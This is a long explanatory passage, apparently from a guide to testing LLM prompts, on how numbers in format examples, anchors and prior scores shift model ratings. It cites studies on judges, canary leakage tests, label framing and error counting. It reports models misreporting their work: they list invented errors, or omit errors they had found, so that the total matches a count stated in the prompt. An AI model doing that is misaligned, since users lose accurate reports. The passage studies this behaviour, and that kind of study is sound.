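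Something like this can happen with LLM judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the baseline condition, the prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide. In a second condition, it added that the text was a revision. In a third, it also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4, without saying that the score was random. The study made 192,000 calls, 100 for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting. The table compares the third condition with the baseline.

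| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in share passing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
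| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models, though two of the falls were tiny. The researchers also give Cohen's d, the change divided by the typical spread of the scores. By that measure Llama 3.2 3B (−0.71) and GPT-4.1 (−0.67) changed more than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (−0.44), whose scores varied more to begin with. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at −0.05 on average, compared with about −0.3 for the other kinds of text.

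Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as ratings shifting towards the prior scores. The main experiment cannot show that, because every prior score was below the pass mark and the texts were mostly good. A judge that marks down anything that has failed before, whatever its score, would give the same results. A few prior scores of 4.8 would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

The researchers looked more closely at GPT-4.1, using one piece of creative writing and four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9). The mean score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. The probability that the score began with a 4 rose from 0.07 to 1.00, and was practically the same for all four prior scores. If the researchers had tried only 2.0, they could have mistaken the drop for an ordinary pull towards that value. Testing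 several values showed that a prior score of 3.9 had much the same effect as one of 1.0.

This probe could have missed small movements, since 4.2 and 4.5 have the same first digit. The baseline was also at the top of the scale, where scores can only fall. This ceiling does not explain the whole effect, because scores also fell by 0.23 on average where the baseline was between 3 and 4.5. Still, a tester would do better to choose items whose scores can move in both directions.

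Another experiment, with GPT-4.1 on a single summary, avoids both problems. It used the same four prior scores and measured their pull on the score itself, with the ordinary prompt and with two attempted remedies.

| Prompt | Mean without prior score | Mean with prior score | Change | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Asks for step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
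| Warns the judge to disregard prior scores and revision data | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

With the ordinary prompt, the pull is enough to explain the fall in scores. The four prior scores average about 2.5, which is 1.8 below the baseline, so a pull of 0.27 would lower the judge's scores by about 0.49 (0.27 × 1.8), close to the actual fall of 0.43. With the warning, the pull disappeared but the scores fell just as far, so something in the added lines still made the judge stricter. A tester who measured only the pull would have thought that the warning worked.

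It is unclear what that something was, because the added lines contained an attempt number and the word "revision" as well as the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that they lacked a matching prompt with an irrelevant number, which the form version provides in the urgency test. The summary experiment also covers only one model and one text, so it shows that a pull and a general shift can occur separately, but not how often they do. Numbers in the prompt can affect counts as well as scores, according to *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026).

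### Categories

Team names have no average, so there is no pull to compute, but the tester can still measure the copy excess in the same way. For each complaint, the tester picks a wrong team at random, puts it in the example, and compares how often the model returns that team with and without the example. Teams that the model rarely returns without the example are again the best choice, so "billing" is a poor one if the model already sends 60% of complaints there.

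Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real marketing messages, which human reviewers had sorted into three classes by compliance with the rules. For each of 219 messages, they picked one of the two wrong labels at random and showed it to GPT-4.1 as an earlier verdict. The model gave that wrong label 11.4% of the time without seeing it and 18.7% after seeing it, a copy excess of 7.3 points. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

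Another 222 messages show why the label shown in the prompt should be chosen at random. An older classifier had mislabelled these messages, and the prompt showed GPT-4.1 the classifier's wrong label. GPT-4.1 gave the same label 81.5% of the time, but it also gave that label 65.8% of the time without seeing it, because messages that mislead one model often mislead another. The copy excess is therefore 15.8 points, which is substantial but about a fifth of the raw figure.

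### Marker strings for free text

A free-text field such as a summary has too many possible values to list a baseline frequency for each. The tester can instead put text in the example that the model would almost never write by itself. Security researchers call this kind of text a canary.

Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, used planted markers called canaries to test whether private data in a prompt's examples could leak into the answers. For each run, a coin toss decided whether one of the examples would contain a canary, and the researchers then tried to tell from the output whether it had been there. They tried three types of canary: a string of 64 random characters (digits and the letters a to f), a string of 16 rare word fragments, and a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west." The 64-character string has 16⁶⁴ possible values, so its baseline is practically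 zero, and a single occurrence in an answer proves that the model copied it from the prompt.

The coin toss provides the baseline at the same time. Let T be the share of runs with the marker in which a checker reports finding it, and F the share of runs without the marker in which the checker reports it by mistake. The copy excess is T − F. Choi and colleagues mainly report the checker's accuracy, a, which is easy to convert when half of the runs contain the marker:

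a = (T + 1 − F) / 2, so T − F = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 50% is what guessing would give and means no detectable copying, while 60% means a copy excess of 20 points.

However, their accuracy figures are a poor guide to ordinary copying. They were looking for the worst case, so their prompts asked the model about the marker, and they refined the wording to get as much leakage as possible. In a test of format examples, the prompt must not mention the marker.

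A random string is also a poor substitute for the contents of a summary. Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less accurately than common ones, and a model might leave out 64 meaningless characters but still copy a plausible detail. For the complaints, an invented detail that no real customer is likely to mention would be more realistic, such as the courier leaving the parcel in a blue wheelbarrow. If the summary of the kettle complaint mentions a wheelbarrow, the model took it from the example. A checker can also recognise the detail if the model rewords it, for example as "garden cart". The tester should rotate several details, and whoever checks the summaries should not know which one was in the prompt.

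Markers do not help with words the model often uses anyway. To test whether "upset" in the sample summary leads the model to describe cheerful customers as upset, the tester can write "upset" in half the examples and "calm" in the other half, and compare how often each word appears in the model's summaries.

### Numbers in questions

Much of the research on pull uses no examples. It puts the number in a question, as psychologists do when they study anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built a set of 100 such questions called SynAnchors. In 60 of them, the model first has to say whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, for instance whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. It then gives its own estimate. The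 researchers collected 100 estimates for a high number and 100 for a low one, and computed an index:

A-Index = |(median with high number − median with low number) / (high number − low number)|

This index is the absolute value of the pull, calculated with medians instead of means. If a model repeats the number in 17% of its replies and otherwise ignores it, the mean moves by 17% of the distance to that number, but the median may hardly move. Because the index is never negative, random differences between the medians cannot cancel out over many questions, so the index tends to be above zero even for a model that ignores the numbers.

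The 11 models scored between 0.28 and 0.62, and six of them reached at least 0.4. People score about 0.4 to 0.6 in comparable experiments, but those figures come from other studies with other questions, so the comparison is rough. Reasoning seems to reduce the pull without removing it. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B (0.32) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.28), had the lowest scores, but GPT-4o was close behind at 0.34, and these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Comparisons within the same model are better evidence. When prompted to set out its own criteria before answering, Llama 3.1 8B's index fell from 0.39 to 0.31, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 0.46 to 0.34.

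The other 40 questions come after an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. Huang and colleagues counted a question as affected if the estimates changed by more than 20% on average and the change was statistically significant. They found that 68% of the questions were affected with Llama 3.2 1B, 15% with DeepSeek-R1 and 5% with Qwen3-235B.

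Jhang tested newer models on 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high number was 1.5 times the true answer and the low number was the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt described the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. Only the first description makes the numbers uninformative, so only there is a pull clearly a fault. Jhang computed the index from logarithms, so that it compares ratios:

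index = (ln estimate_high − ln estimate_low) / (ln number_high − ln number_low)

With supposedly random numbers, the index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. It was 0.95 for Qwen3 8B, whose estimates moved almost in proportion to the number. The low scores are only partly reassuring, because GPT-6.1 Sol knew too many of the answers for Jhang to run the planned tests on it. A model that knows how many fjords Norway has can ignore any number in the question, but it has no such fact to recall when judging how urgent a cracked kettle is.

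Anchoring questions also differ from format examples because they present the number as a possible answer and usually make the model compare it with the true one. The 73 in the format example belongs to another complaint, and the model has no instruction to consider it, which should weaken its pull. But it follows the same field name and punctuation that the model is about to write, which should make it easier to repeat exactly. A model's score on anchoring questions therefore can't replace measuring the pull and copy excess of the example itself.

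## Telling suggestibility apart from format compliance

Copy excess and pull measure how strongly the 73 in an example affects a model's urgency ratings, but they don't explain why it does. The model may be treating the example as an instruction to return 73 by default unless the complaint gives a reason not to. It may be copying the format, writing 73 because 73 followed the word "urgency" a few lines earlier. Or the number may have changed its judgement, so that it judges a cracked kettle to be more urgent than it would without the example.

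The remedy depends on the cause. If the model treats the number as an instruction, the company can reword the line that introduces the example. If it imitates the filled-in field, leaving the field empty should be enough. But if any mention of 73 makes complaints seem more urgent, the company has to keep stray numbers out of the whole prompt.

### Separating the template from the value

A format example combines a template, which shows the fields and punctuation, with a value. A tester can separate their effects with four prompts, all of which describe the two fields in words and ask for JSON. One prompt adds nothing else. Another adds a template whose urgency field states only the type of value that belongs there:

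`{"urgency": <whole number from 0 to 100>, "team": <team name>}`

A prompt with the value but no template contains the sentence "An urgency rating could be 73, for instance." The remaining prompt puts the value into the template:

`{"urgency": 73, "team": <team name>}`

The team field stays a placeholder here, so the two templates differ only in the urgency field. The tester runs every complaint with all four prompts and scores each reply twice: for validity, which is whether the company's software can read it, and for content, which is the urgency rating it contains. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

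| Added to the prompt | Valid replies | Mean urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 52 |
| Template with an empty typed field | 97% | 52 |
| 73 in a sentence | 63% | 55 |
| Template with 73 in the field | 98% | 58 |

The template raises validity by 35 points, from 62% to 97% without the value and from 63% to 98% with it. The value adds only one point, with or without the template, so the company could get almost all of the benefit from the empty template.

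The template alone leaves the mean rating at 52. The value raises it by 3 points without the template and by 6 points with it. The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

interaction = (58 − 52) − (55 − 52) = 3 points

Imitation of a filled-in field cannot explain the 3-point rise from the sentence, because that prompt has no field. It could explain the further 3 points, but so could obedience, since a filled-in field looks like the default on a form. As in the earlier test, the tester should also rerun both prompts that contain a value, replacing that value with 27.

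Combining validity and content into one score would hide the problem. Suppose the company counts a reply as correct if its software can read it and the rating is within ten points of a clerk's. Among readable replies, 70% are within ten points with the bare prompt and 60% with the full example. Multiplying by the share of replies that are readable gives a combined score of 0.62 × 0.70, or 43%, with the bare prompt and 0.98 × 0.60, or 59%, with the example. The example appears to help, although it made the ratings worse.

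The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as valid. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that models with at least 1.5 billion weights reliably included the requested JSON object, but that only a few consistently returned nothing else. The same replies can therefore score high or low on validity, depending on whether the software accepts a sentence before the opening bracket. That study scored content only for models that produced valid JSON at least 90% of the time. That cut-off makes sense for choosing a model, but here it would exclude both prompts that have no template.

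Keeping those prompts creates a different problem, because an unreadable reply has no rating. The bare prompt's mean of 52 therefore covers only 62% of the complaints, and these may not be typical. For example, the model may tend to answer trivial complaints in plain sentences. The effects of the value are fairly safe from this problem, because each compares two prompts with nearly the same validity. The interaction is less safe, because it compares an effect on about three fifths of the complaints with an effect on nearly all of them. If the number has more influence on complaints that the model would otherwise answer in plain sentences, the interaction will be positive even if the template doesn't strengthen that influence. The tester can check for this by recalculating all four means from only the complaints that got a readable reply to every prompt. A person could also extract ratings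 from many of the unreadable replies, preferably without knowing which prompt produced them.

An interaction also needs more data than a simple effect. If each prompt gets its own n complaints and the ratings have a standard deviation of s, then

standard error of an effect = s √(2/n)

standard error of the interaction = s √(4/n)

With 400 readable replies per prompt and a standard deviation of 20, the standard errors are 1.4 points for the effect and 2.0 for the interaction. The 95% interval for the 6-point effect runs from 3.2 to 8.8, but the interval for the interaction runs from −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero. Running the same complaints with all four prompts helps, because the tester can then calculate the interaction for each complaint, and differences between complaints cancel out.

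### Keeping the content and changing its label

If a model is following instructions, it should matter whether the prompt presents a value as an instruction or as an example. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested this with 500 ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and asserted it in a line above the question, such as "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option. They varied only the label in front of that line. The adoption rate is the share of questions for which the model gave the asserted wrong option.

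| Model | Correct without the line | Adoption, no label | Adoption, "Instruction:" | Adoption, "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

With the label "Reference:", GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 80.2% of the time. Every model adopted the wrong answer least often with "Example:". GPT-5.5 adopted it under "Instruction:" but not under "Example:" on 421 questions, and did the reverse on none.

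These rates include wrong answers that the models would have given anyway. The asserted option was chosen at random from nine wrong options, so a model should pick it by chance on about a ninth of the questions it gets wrong. Qwen2.5 7B gets 58% wrong, which gives a chance rate of about 6%, so its 7.8% under "Example:" is barely above chance. For Llama 3 8B the chance rate is about 8%, and its actual rate is about 24 points higher.

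In all four models, "Example:" lowered adoption by more than "Instruction:" raised it. Llama 3 8B adopted more wrong answers under the made-up label "Zorple:" (88.4%) than under "Instruction:". The models seem to use a bare claim about the answer unless something signals that it does not apply, and "Example:" seems to be such a signal.

The label affected the probabilities the models assigned to the answers as well as their final wording. In Qwen2.5 7B, Zhu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the wrong and right options before the model wrote anything. Under "Instruction:", the wrong option's log-probability was higher by 9.2 on average, making it about 10,000 times as probable as the right one. Under "Example:", it was lower by 5.7, making the wrong option about 300 times less probable. The label still had an effect when the prompt ended with an instruction to answer from the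 reference above. That instruction raised GPT-5.5's adoption to 99.6% under "Reference:", but only to 26.8% under "Example:".

On school arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 never adopted a wrong answer that the prompt presented as a previous solution, and an older DeepSeek model adopted 7.5% of wrong answers given as hints. Zhu and colleagues infer that models adopt a claim when they can reuse it directly, but not when the task makes them work out the answer. But the wording of the claim changed along with the task, so the arithmetic may not be the only reason for the difference. An urgency rating is more like the multiple-choice case because a model can fill it in without calculating anything.

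The researchers also put one label inside another. GPT-5.5 adopted 82.6% of the wrong answers under "Reference:" alone and 11.0% under "Example:" alone. The rate was 28.2% for a reference inside an example and 5.8% for an instruction inside an example, so the words "Reference" and "Instruction" do not trigger adoption by themselves. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the outer label limits how the model reads the inner one. But the rate for an example inside a reference was 26.2%, almost the same as for the opposite order. This would also fit the simpler explanation that the word "Example" lowers adoption wherever it appears.

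In the last check, the options had no letters and the model had to answer in a short phrase. GPT-5.5 still adopted 76.0% of the wrong answers under "Reference:", 52.6% under "Instruction:" and 5.2% under "Example:", so it was not merely copying a letter. Without a label, adoption fell from 72.4% to 15.2%, so how often the models adopt an unlabelled claim depends heavily on the form of the answer.

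The low rates under "Example:" don't show that format examples are harmless. As Zhu and colleagues point out, their line is not a worked demonstration. It has no question of its own, so without a label it reads as a claim about the question that follows. Once the label marks it as an example, the model can ignore the whole line. The company's model can't ignore the format example, because it has to copy the field names and punctuation without copying the 73. With a worked example, the model should also learn something from the pairing of complaint and answer, since the answer is correct for that complaint. Another difference is that exam questions have right answers that a model may know, while the urgency of a cracked kettle is a matter of judgement.

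Wording has a similar effect on ratings. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then repeated each dilemma with a position the model had not favoured. The prompt either told the model to consider that position when answering or mentioned that some people think it reasonable. GPT-5.4 preferred the planted position to its original favourite in 84.8% of cases after the instruction and 7.3% after the mention. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 53.8% and 5.8%. The gap was smallest in DeepSeek-V3.2, at 54.5% and 36.3%. Imitation can't easily explain these gaps, because both versions of the prompt contain the same number.

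Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, used something closer to a filled-in field. In one of their games, seven models chose how many tokens to take from a shared pool, from 0 to 30, after reading a line that already stated a choice, such as 26. A second sentence explained the number in one of four ways. One version called it pre-selected but open to change, and another called it the system's suggestion. The researchers calculated a copy excess from probabilities, measuring how much more probable the stated number was than under a prompt without it. Averaged over the models, the copy excess was positive for every number in this game, including 26, which does not follow from any strategy for the game. It was smallest when the sentence invited the model to select whatever number it preferred, and the same model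 could have a large copy excess with one wording and almost none with another. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore mistake an effect of that wording for a general tendency of the model.

The company can run the same kind of test on its own example. It keeps the JSON line with the 73 and introduces it as "Default values", "Example of the format" or "Example of the format, with made-up values". If the share of outputs with 73 drops sharply from the first wording to the last, the model was probably treating the number as an instruction. If the share hardly changes, it was more likely imitating the example.

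A stronger version explicitly tells the model not to use the number. If an effect is mere compliance with an instruction, an explicit instruction to the contrary should remove it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies this reasoning. In that study, models reported less aversion after using a tool whose description promised relief, and telling them to treat such language as cosmetic did not remove the effect. However, one model stopped using the tool altogether, so the instruction changed more than the researchers intended. A persistent effect is also ambiguous, because the model may have failed to follow the new instruction. An instruction may also remove only part of an effect. In the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the warning removed the pull but not the fall in scores.

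### Whether the substance moves with the number

Another way to distinguish compliance from changed judgement is to check whether the work behind a model's reported number changes with the number. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* does this for proofreading with ErrorBench, a set of 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator marked three to seven grammatical errors in each passage. Six models had to list the errors in each passage and give the total.

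The prompt had five versions. One asked whether the text had errors, and one said that it had some. The other three stated an exact number of errors, which was the true count, two more, or two fewer. The highest and lowest stated counts differ by four, so the pull is the change in the reported count between those two versions, divided by four.

In a second run, on 83 of the passages, the models also had to supply a corrected text. This run has two scores, each from 0 to 1. The count score measures only how well the reported total agrees with the annotator's. Reporting six errors where there are four gives 0.8, even if all six are imaginary. The edit score compares the model's corrections with those of two annotators. The table shows the pull from the main run and both scores from the second run, before and after the true count was added to the prompt.

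| Model | Pull of the stated count | Count score | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.72 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.58 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.99 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.83 → 0.93 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 | 0.68 → 0.91 | 0.42 → 0.57 |

When the error count stated in the prompt rose by four, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors. They repeated the inflated count exactly in 93 to 100% of replies, while the Gemini models never did. Stating the true count raised the count score by 0.22 on average but the edit score by only 0.04, so most of the apparent improvement came from the number in the prompt, not from better proofreading.

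Individual replies show how the models reached the stated totals. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it listed that error and five false ones, including four stray spaces that were not in the text. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven errors when given no count, including the misspelling "intesively". When told there were two, it listed only two and left out "intesively". It had shown it could spot the misspelling, so it more likely shortened its list to match the count than judged the word correct.

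The difference between model families is less clear than the pulls suggest. In the main run, the Gemini models reported too few errors regardless of the prompt, which makes it hard to tell, according to the study, whether they resist the stated number or are just reluctant to report errors. The second run casts more doubt on the difference, because stating the true count raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's count score from 0.68 to 0.91 there, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 in the main run. The second run both asked for a corrected text and allowed longer replies, and either change might explain the larger increase.

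Gemini's edit scores also combine validity and content. Both models often left out the corrected text, and the study counted each omission as a reply without corrections. When the prompt stated the true count, omissions by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 47 to 29 out of 83, and its edit score rose. Omissions by Gemini 2.5 Flash increased from 23 to 44, and its score fell. These score changes may have had little to do with how well the models proofread.

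ErrorBench shows that a stated number can change a total without a matching change in the work behind it. It does not identify the reason, and the study acknowledges that its design "does not separate anchoring from output imitation or instruction following". It also does not test suggestibility as defined here, because the stated count is a claim about the text the model has to check, and a cooperative reader would give that claim some weight.

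For the urgency ratings, the tester needs a second measure of urgency for which the example gives no value. The tester could ask, in a separate call with the same example in the prompt, how soon the company should answer the customer. If the 73 raises the ratings but leaves the deadlines unchanged, the example has probably changed the number the model writes without changing its assessment of the complaints. The calls should be separate because having just written 73 may lead the model to give a matching deadline.

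The order of the complaints also helps distinguish two patterns that can produce the same mean rating. If the example raises all ratings by about six points, the most urgent complaints still come first, and the company could correct for the shift by subtracting six. If it changes some ratings to 73 and leaves the others alone, trivial complaints will rank above serious ones.

A model's answer may change in substance without any change in the model's own assessment. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle. They used truth probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Prompts and examples changed what the models said but had little effect on that internal representation. However, the models were openly asked to voice a character's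 views, so the finding may not carry over to a rating that the company wants to reflect the model's own assessment.

### When following an example is reasonable

One objection applies to all these tests. A model that moves its ratings towards 73 might be drawing a sensible conclusion about the company's scale rather than being suggestible, just as a new clerk might after seeing a 73 on a form.

It is possible to work out roughly how far that inference should go. Suppose individual ratings vary around the company's average with a standard deviation of σ, and the clerk's uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of τ. If both follow a normal distribution, the clerk should move the estimate of the average towards a single observed rating by the fraction

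w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With σ = 20 and τ = 10, w is 100/500, or 0.2. A clerk who expected an average of 52 and then saw one 73 should raise that estimate by 0.2 × 21, or about 4 points. If the clerk then raises every rating by the same amount, the pull is 0.2. The invented pull of 0.24 from the earlier test is not much larger, so a moderate pull does not by itself prove a fault.

This reasoning can't explain everything in the invented results. A higher estimate of the average is a reason to raise all ratings a little, but not to return exactly 73 more often, so it doesn't explain the copy excess of 17 points. It also doesn't easily explain the interaction, because the number carries about the same information in a sentence as in a template, and a rational reader should respond to both similarly.

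Some findings about anchoring do fit the objection. The formula implies that a reader who is less sure beforehand should give the new number more weight. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence were susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, while confident models resisted them even when they were wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* treats this as a lack of robustness, but rational updating would produce the same pattern, provided the anchor carries some information.

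Stronger models also respond less to numbers that are obviously irrelevant. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a number within the question, such as 2,500 fjords, clearly affected Qwen3-235B on 33% of questions, compared with 5% for an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine. For GPT-4o, the figures were 37% and 13%. Unlike the slot machine's number, the 2,500 is a clue to the right order of magnitude. Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite pattern, with 48% for numbers within the question and 68% for irrelevant ones. These comparisons are rough because the researchers used different criteria for the two kinds of question.

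Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, chose a task with a known rational answer. They showed open-weight models a series of coin flips and measured the probability that the models gave to heads on the next flip. For someone who at first considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely, the rational estimate after k heads in n flips is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

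Three heads in four flips, for example, give 4/6, or 67%. Before seeing any flips, all the models favoured heads. Just three flips brought their estimates considerably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips improved them further, but even 100 did not eliminate the error. The researchers conclude that the models update in a broadly rational way and that most of the remaining error comes from their initial preference for heads.

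That conclusion needs a qualification. When the coin's bias changed halfway through a series, the models followed the change faster than the simple formula allows. Gupta and colleagues therefore fitted a version that forgets. After each flip, it multiplies the accumulated weights for heads (α) and tails (β) by a factor γ and adds 1 to the side that came up:

α ← γα + 1 if heads, otherwise γα

β ← γβ + 1 if tails, otherwise γβ

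estimate = α / (α + β)

With γ = 1, earlier flips are not discounted. With a smaller γ, the latest flip's share of the estimate approaches 1 − γ as flips accumulate. The fitted γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives the latest flip 12% of the weight. It was 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which raises that weight to 53% and 69%. A model that bases over two thirds of its estimate on the last flip is close to repeating the last example, although the researchers describe the discount as slight.

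*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later gave seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0 or 100% when the rational estimate was still moderate. A model can therefore treat examples as evidence and still give them far too much weight.

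The objection is also weaker because the coin flips, unlike a format example, were real samples from the process the model had to predict. The 73 is a single number that someone typed to fill a field, and the formula for w applies only if 73 is a typical rating from the company's records.

The tester can settle where the number comes from by saying in the prompt that a computer drew the 73 at random between 0 and 100. The number then carries no information about the company's ratings, so it should not affect the model's answer. Any pull towards it is suggestibility, as it was for Qwen3 8B in Jhang's test with supposedly random numbers.

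For comparison, another version of the prompt should describe the number as the rating of an ordinary complaint from the previous week. Suppose the pull is 0.30 with this description and 0.16 when the prompt calls the number random. The difference of 0.14 could be a reasonable response to the number's stated origin, but the pull of 0.16 from a random number could not. If both pulls were 0.30, the stated origin would be having no effect.

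The wording of the announcement also matters. "Drawn at random" states a fact and leaves the model to infer that the number is irrelevant. "Ignore this number" is an instruction, and obeying it does not show that the model can tell informative numbers from uninformative ones. A model may also fail to use a fact it is given. In the coin experiment, stating how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. It had more effect on tuned models, but they still leaned towards heads. If the number still shifts the ratings after the announcement, the tester can ask in a separate call where the 73 came from. A correct answer would show that the model has the information but is not using it in its ratings.

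## Ruling out other causes of a change in structured answers

Suppose the company adds the format example and its urgency ratings rise. The 73 in the example may be the cause, but other things changed too. The prompt now specifies JSON in a particular shape, the model may write the fields in a different order, and the company's software can read replies it used to discard. If the company ran the two prompts a week apart, the model may also have changed. Each of these is a possible *confound*, something that changes along with the factor under test and could explain the result instead.

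### The required format

A format request can change answers even if it contains no value to copy. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models ten problems about dividing goods fairly among a few people who valued them differently. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The researchers normally let the model answer in any form, then asked it in a second prompt to convert its answer to JSON. For comparison, they also asked for JSON in the first prompt, which changed the most frequent answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o, five for Llama 3 70B, six for Gemini 1.5 Pro and seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

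When replies were in JSON from the start, they became more uniform, and several models more often gave each item to whoever valued it most. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the template led the models to look for the best recipient for each item instead of judging the division as a whole. Counting only the most frequent answer may exaggerate the effect, since a small shift can change which answer that is. In one problem, GPT-4o's most frequent answer made up only 29% of its replies. A tester should therefore compare how often every answer occurs.

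The company can use the same two-step control. In the first call, the model assesses the complaint in plain words and gives a rating. Only the second call, which asks for the JSON, includes the format example. The model chooses a rating before it sees the example's 73, so if the JSON has a different number, the change must have happened during the conversion.

Converting a free answer into a required format can also change the score, however. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models problems in maths, science and logic, using four output formats. Models were significantly more accurate when they answered freely and then converted the answer than when they answered directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons, and significantly less accurate in two. But on the science questions, four of the models scored 4 to 8 points higher after conversion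 than in their free answers, and one scored 7 points lower. Changing only the format would have left the scores the same. The conversion prompt repeated the task, which may have led the models to reconsider, so a tester should compare the answers to each item before and after conversion.

Some newer commercial models seem less sensitive to the format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average when Lee and colleagues asked for structured answers, and GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on the logic puzzles.

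### Enforced schemas

Many services can also enforce a schema, a formal description of the fields and the type of value each may hold. In this process, called constrained decoding, the software rules out tokens that would break the schema at every step, rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens and picks one of them. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a reply then cannot leave out a required field or use a value that is not on a fixed list.

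Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give an argument that enforcement alone does no harm. Let P be the probability that the model, without enforcement, writes the right answer in the right format. Let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t of that answer. With enforcement, the probability becomes

P_enforced = P / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

Z_t is never greater than 1, so enforcement cannot lower the probability. If P is 0.55 and the model begins with the required bracket 80% of the time but otherwise keeps to the format, enforcement raises P to 0.55 / 0.8, or about 0.69.

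The proof assumes that the schema permits the right answer and that any reasoning is already complete. If the schema also governs the reasoning, enforcing it can raise or lower accuracy. In experiments that used the same prompt and output format with and without enforcement, accuracy was generally as high or higher with enforcement. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the losses in earlier studies came mostly from comparing prompts with different instructions.

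Lee and colleagues agree that the format request causes most of the loss in accuracy, but they also found a small loss from enforcement. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software enforced it as well. The share of valid replies rose from 55.7% to 92.2%. Scoring explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as right. Enforcement therefore raises scores by making answers readable only under the first method. Lee and colleagues' schemas also included the reasoning, a case the proof does not cover.

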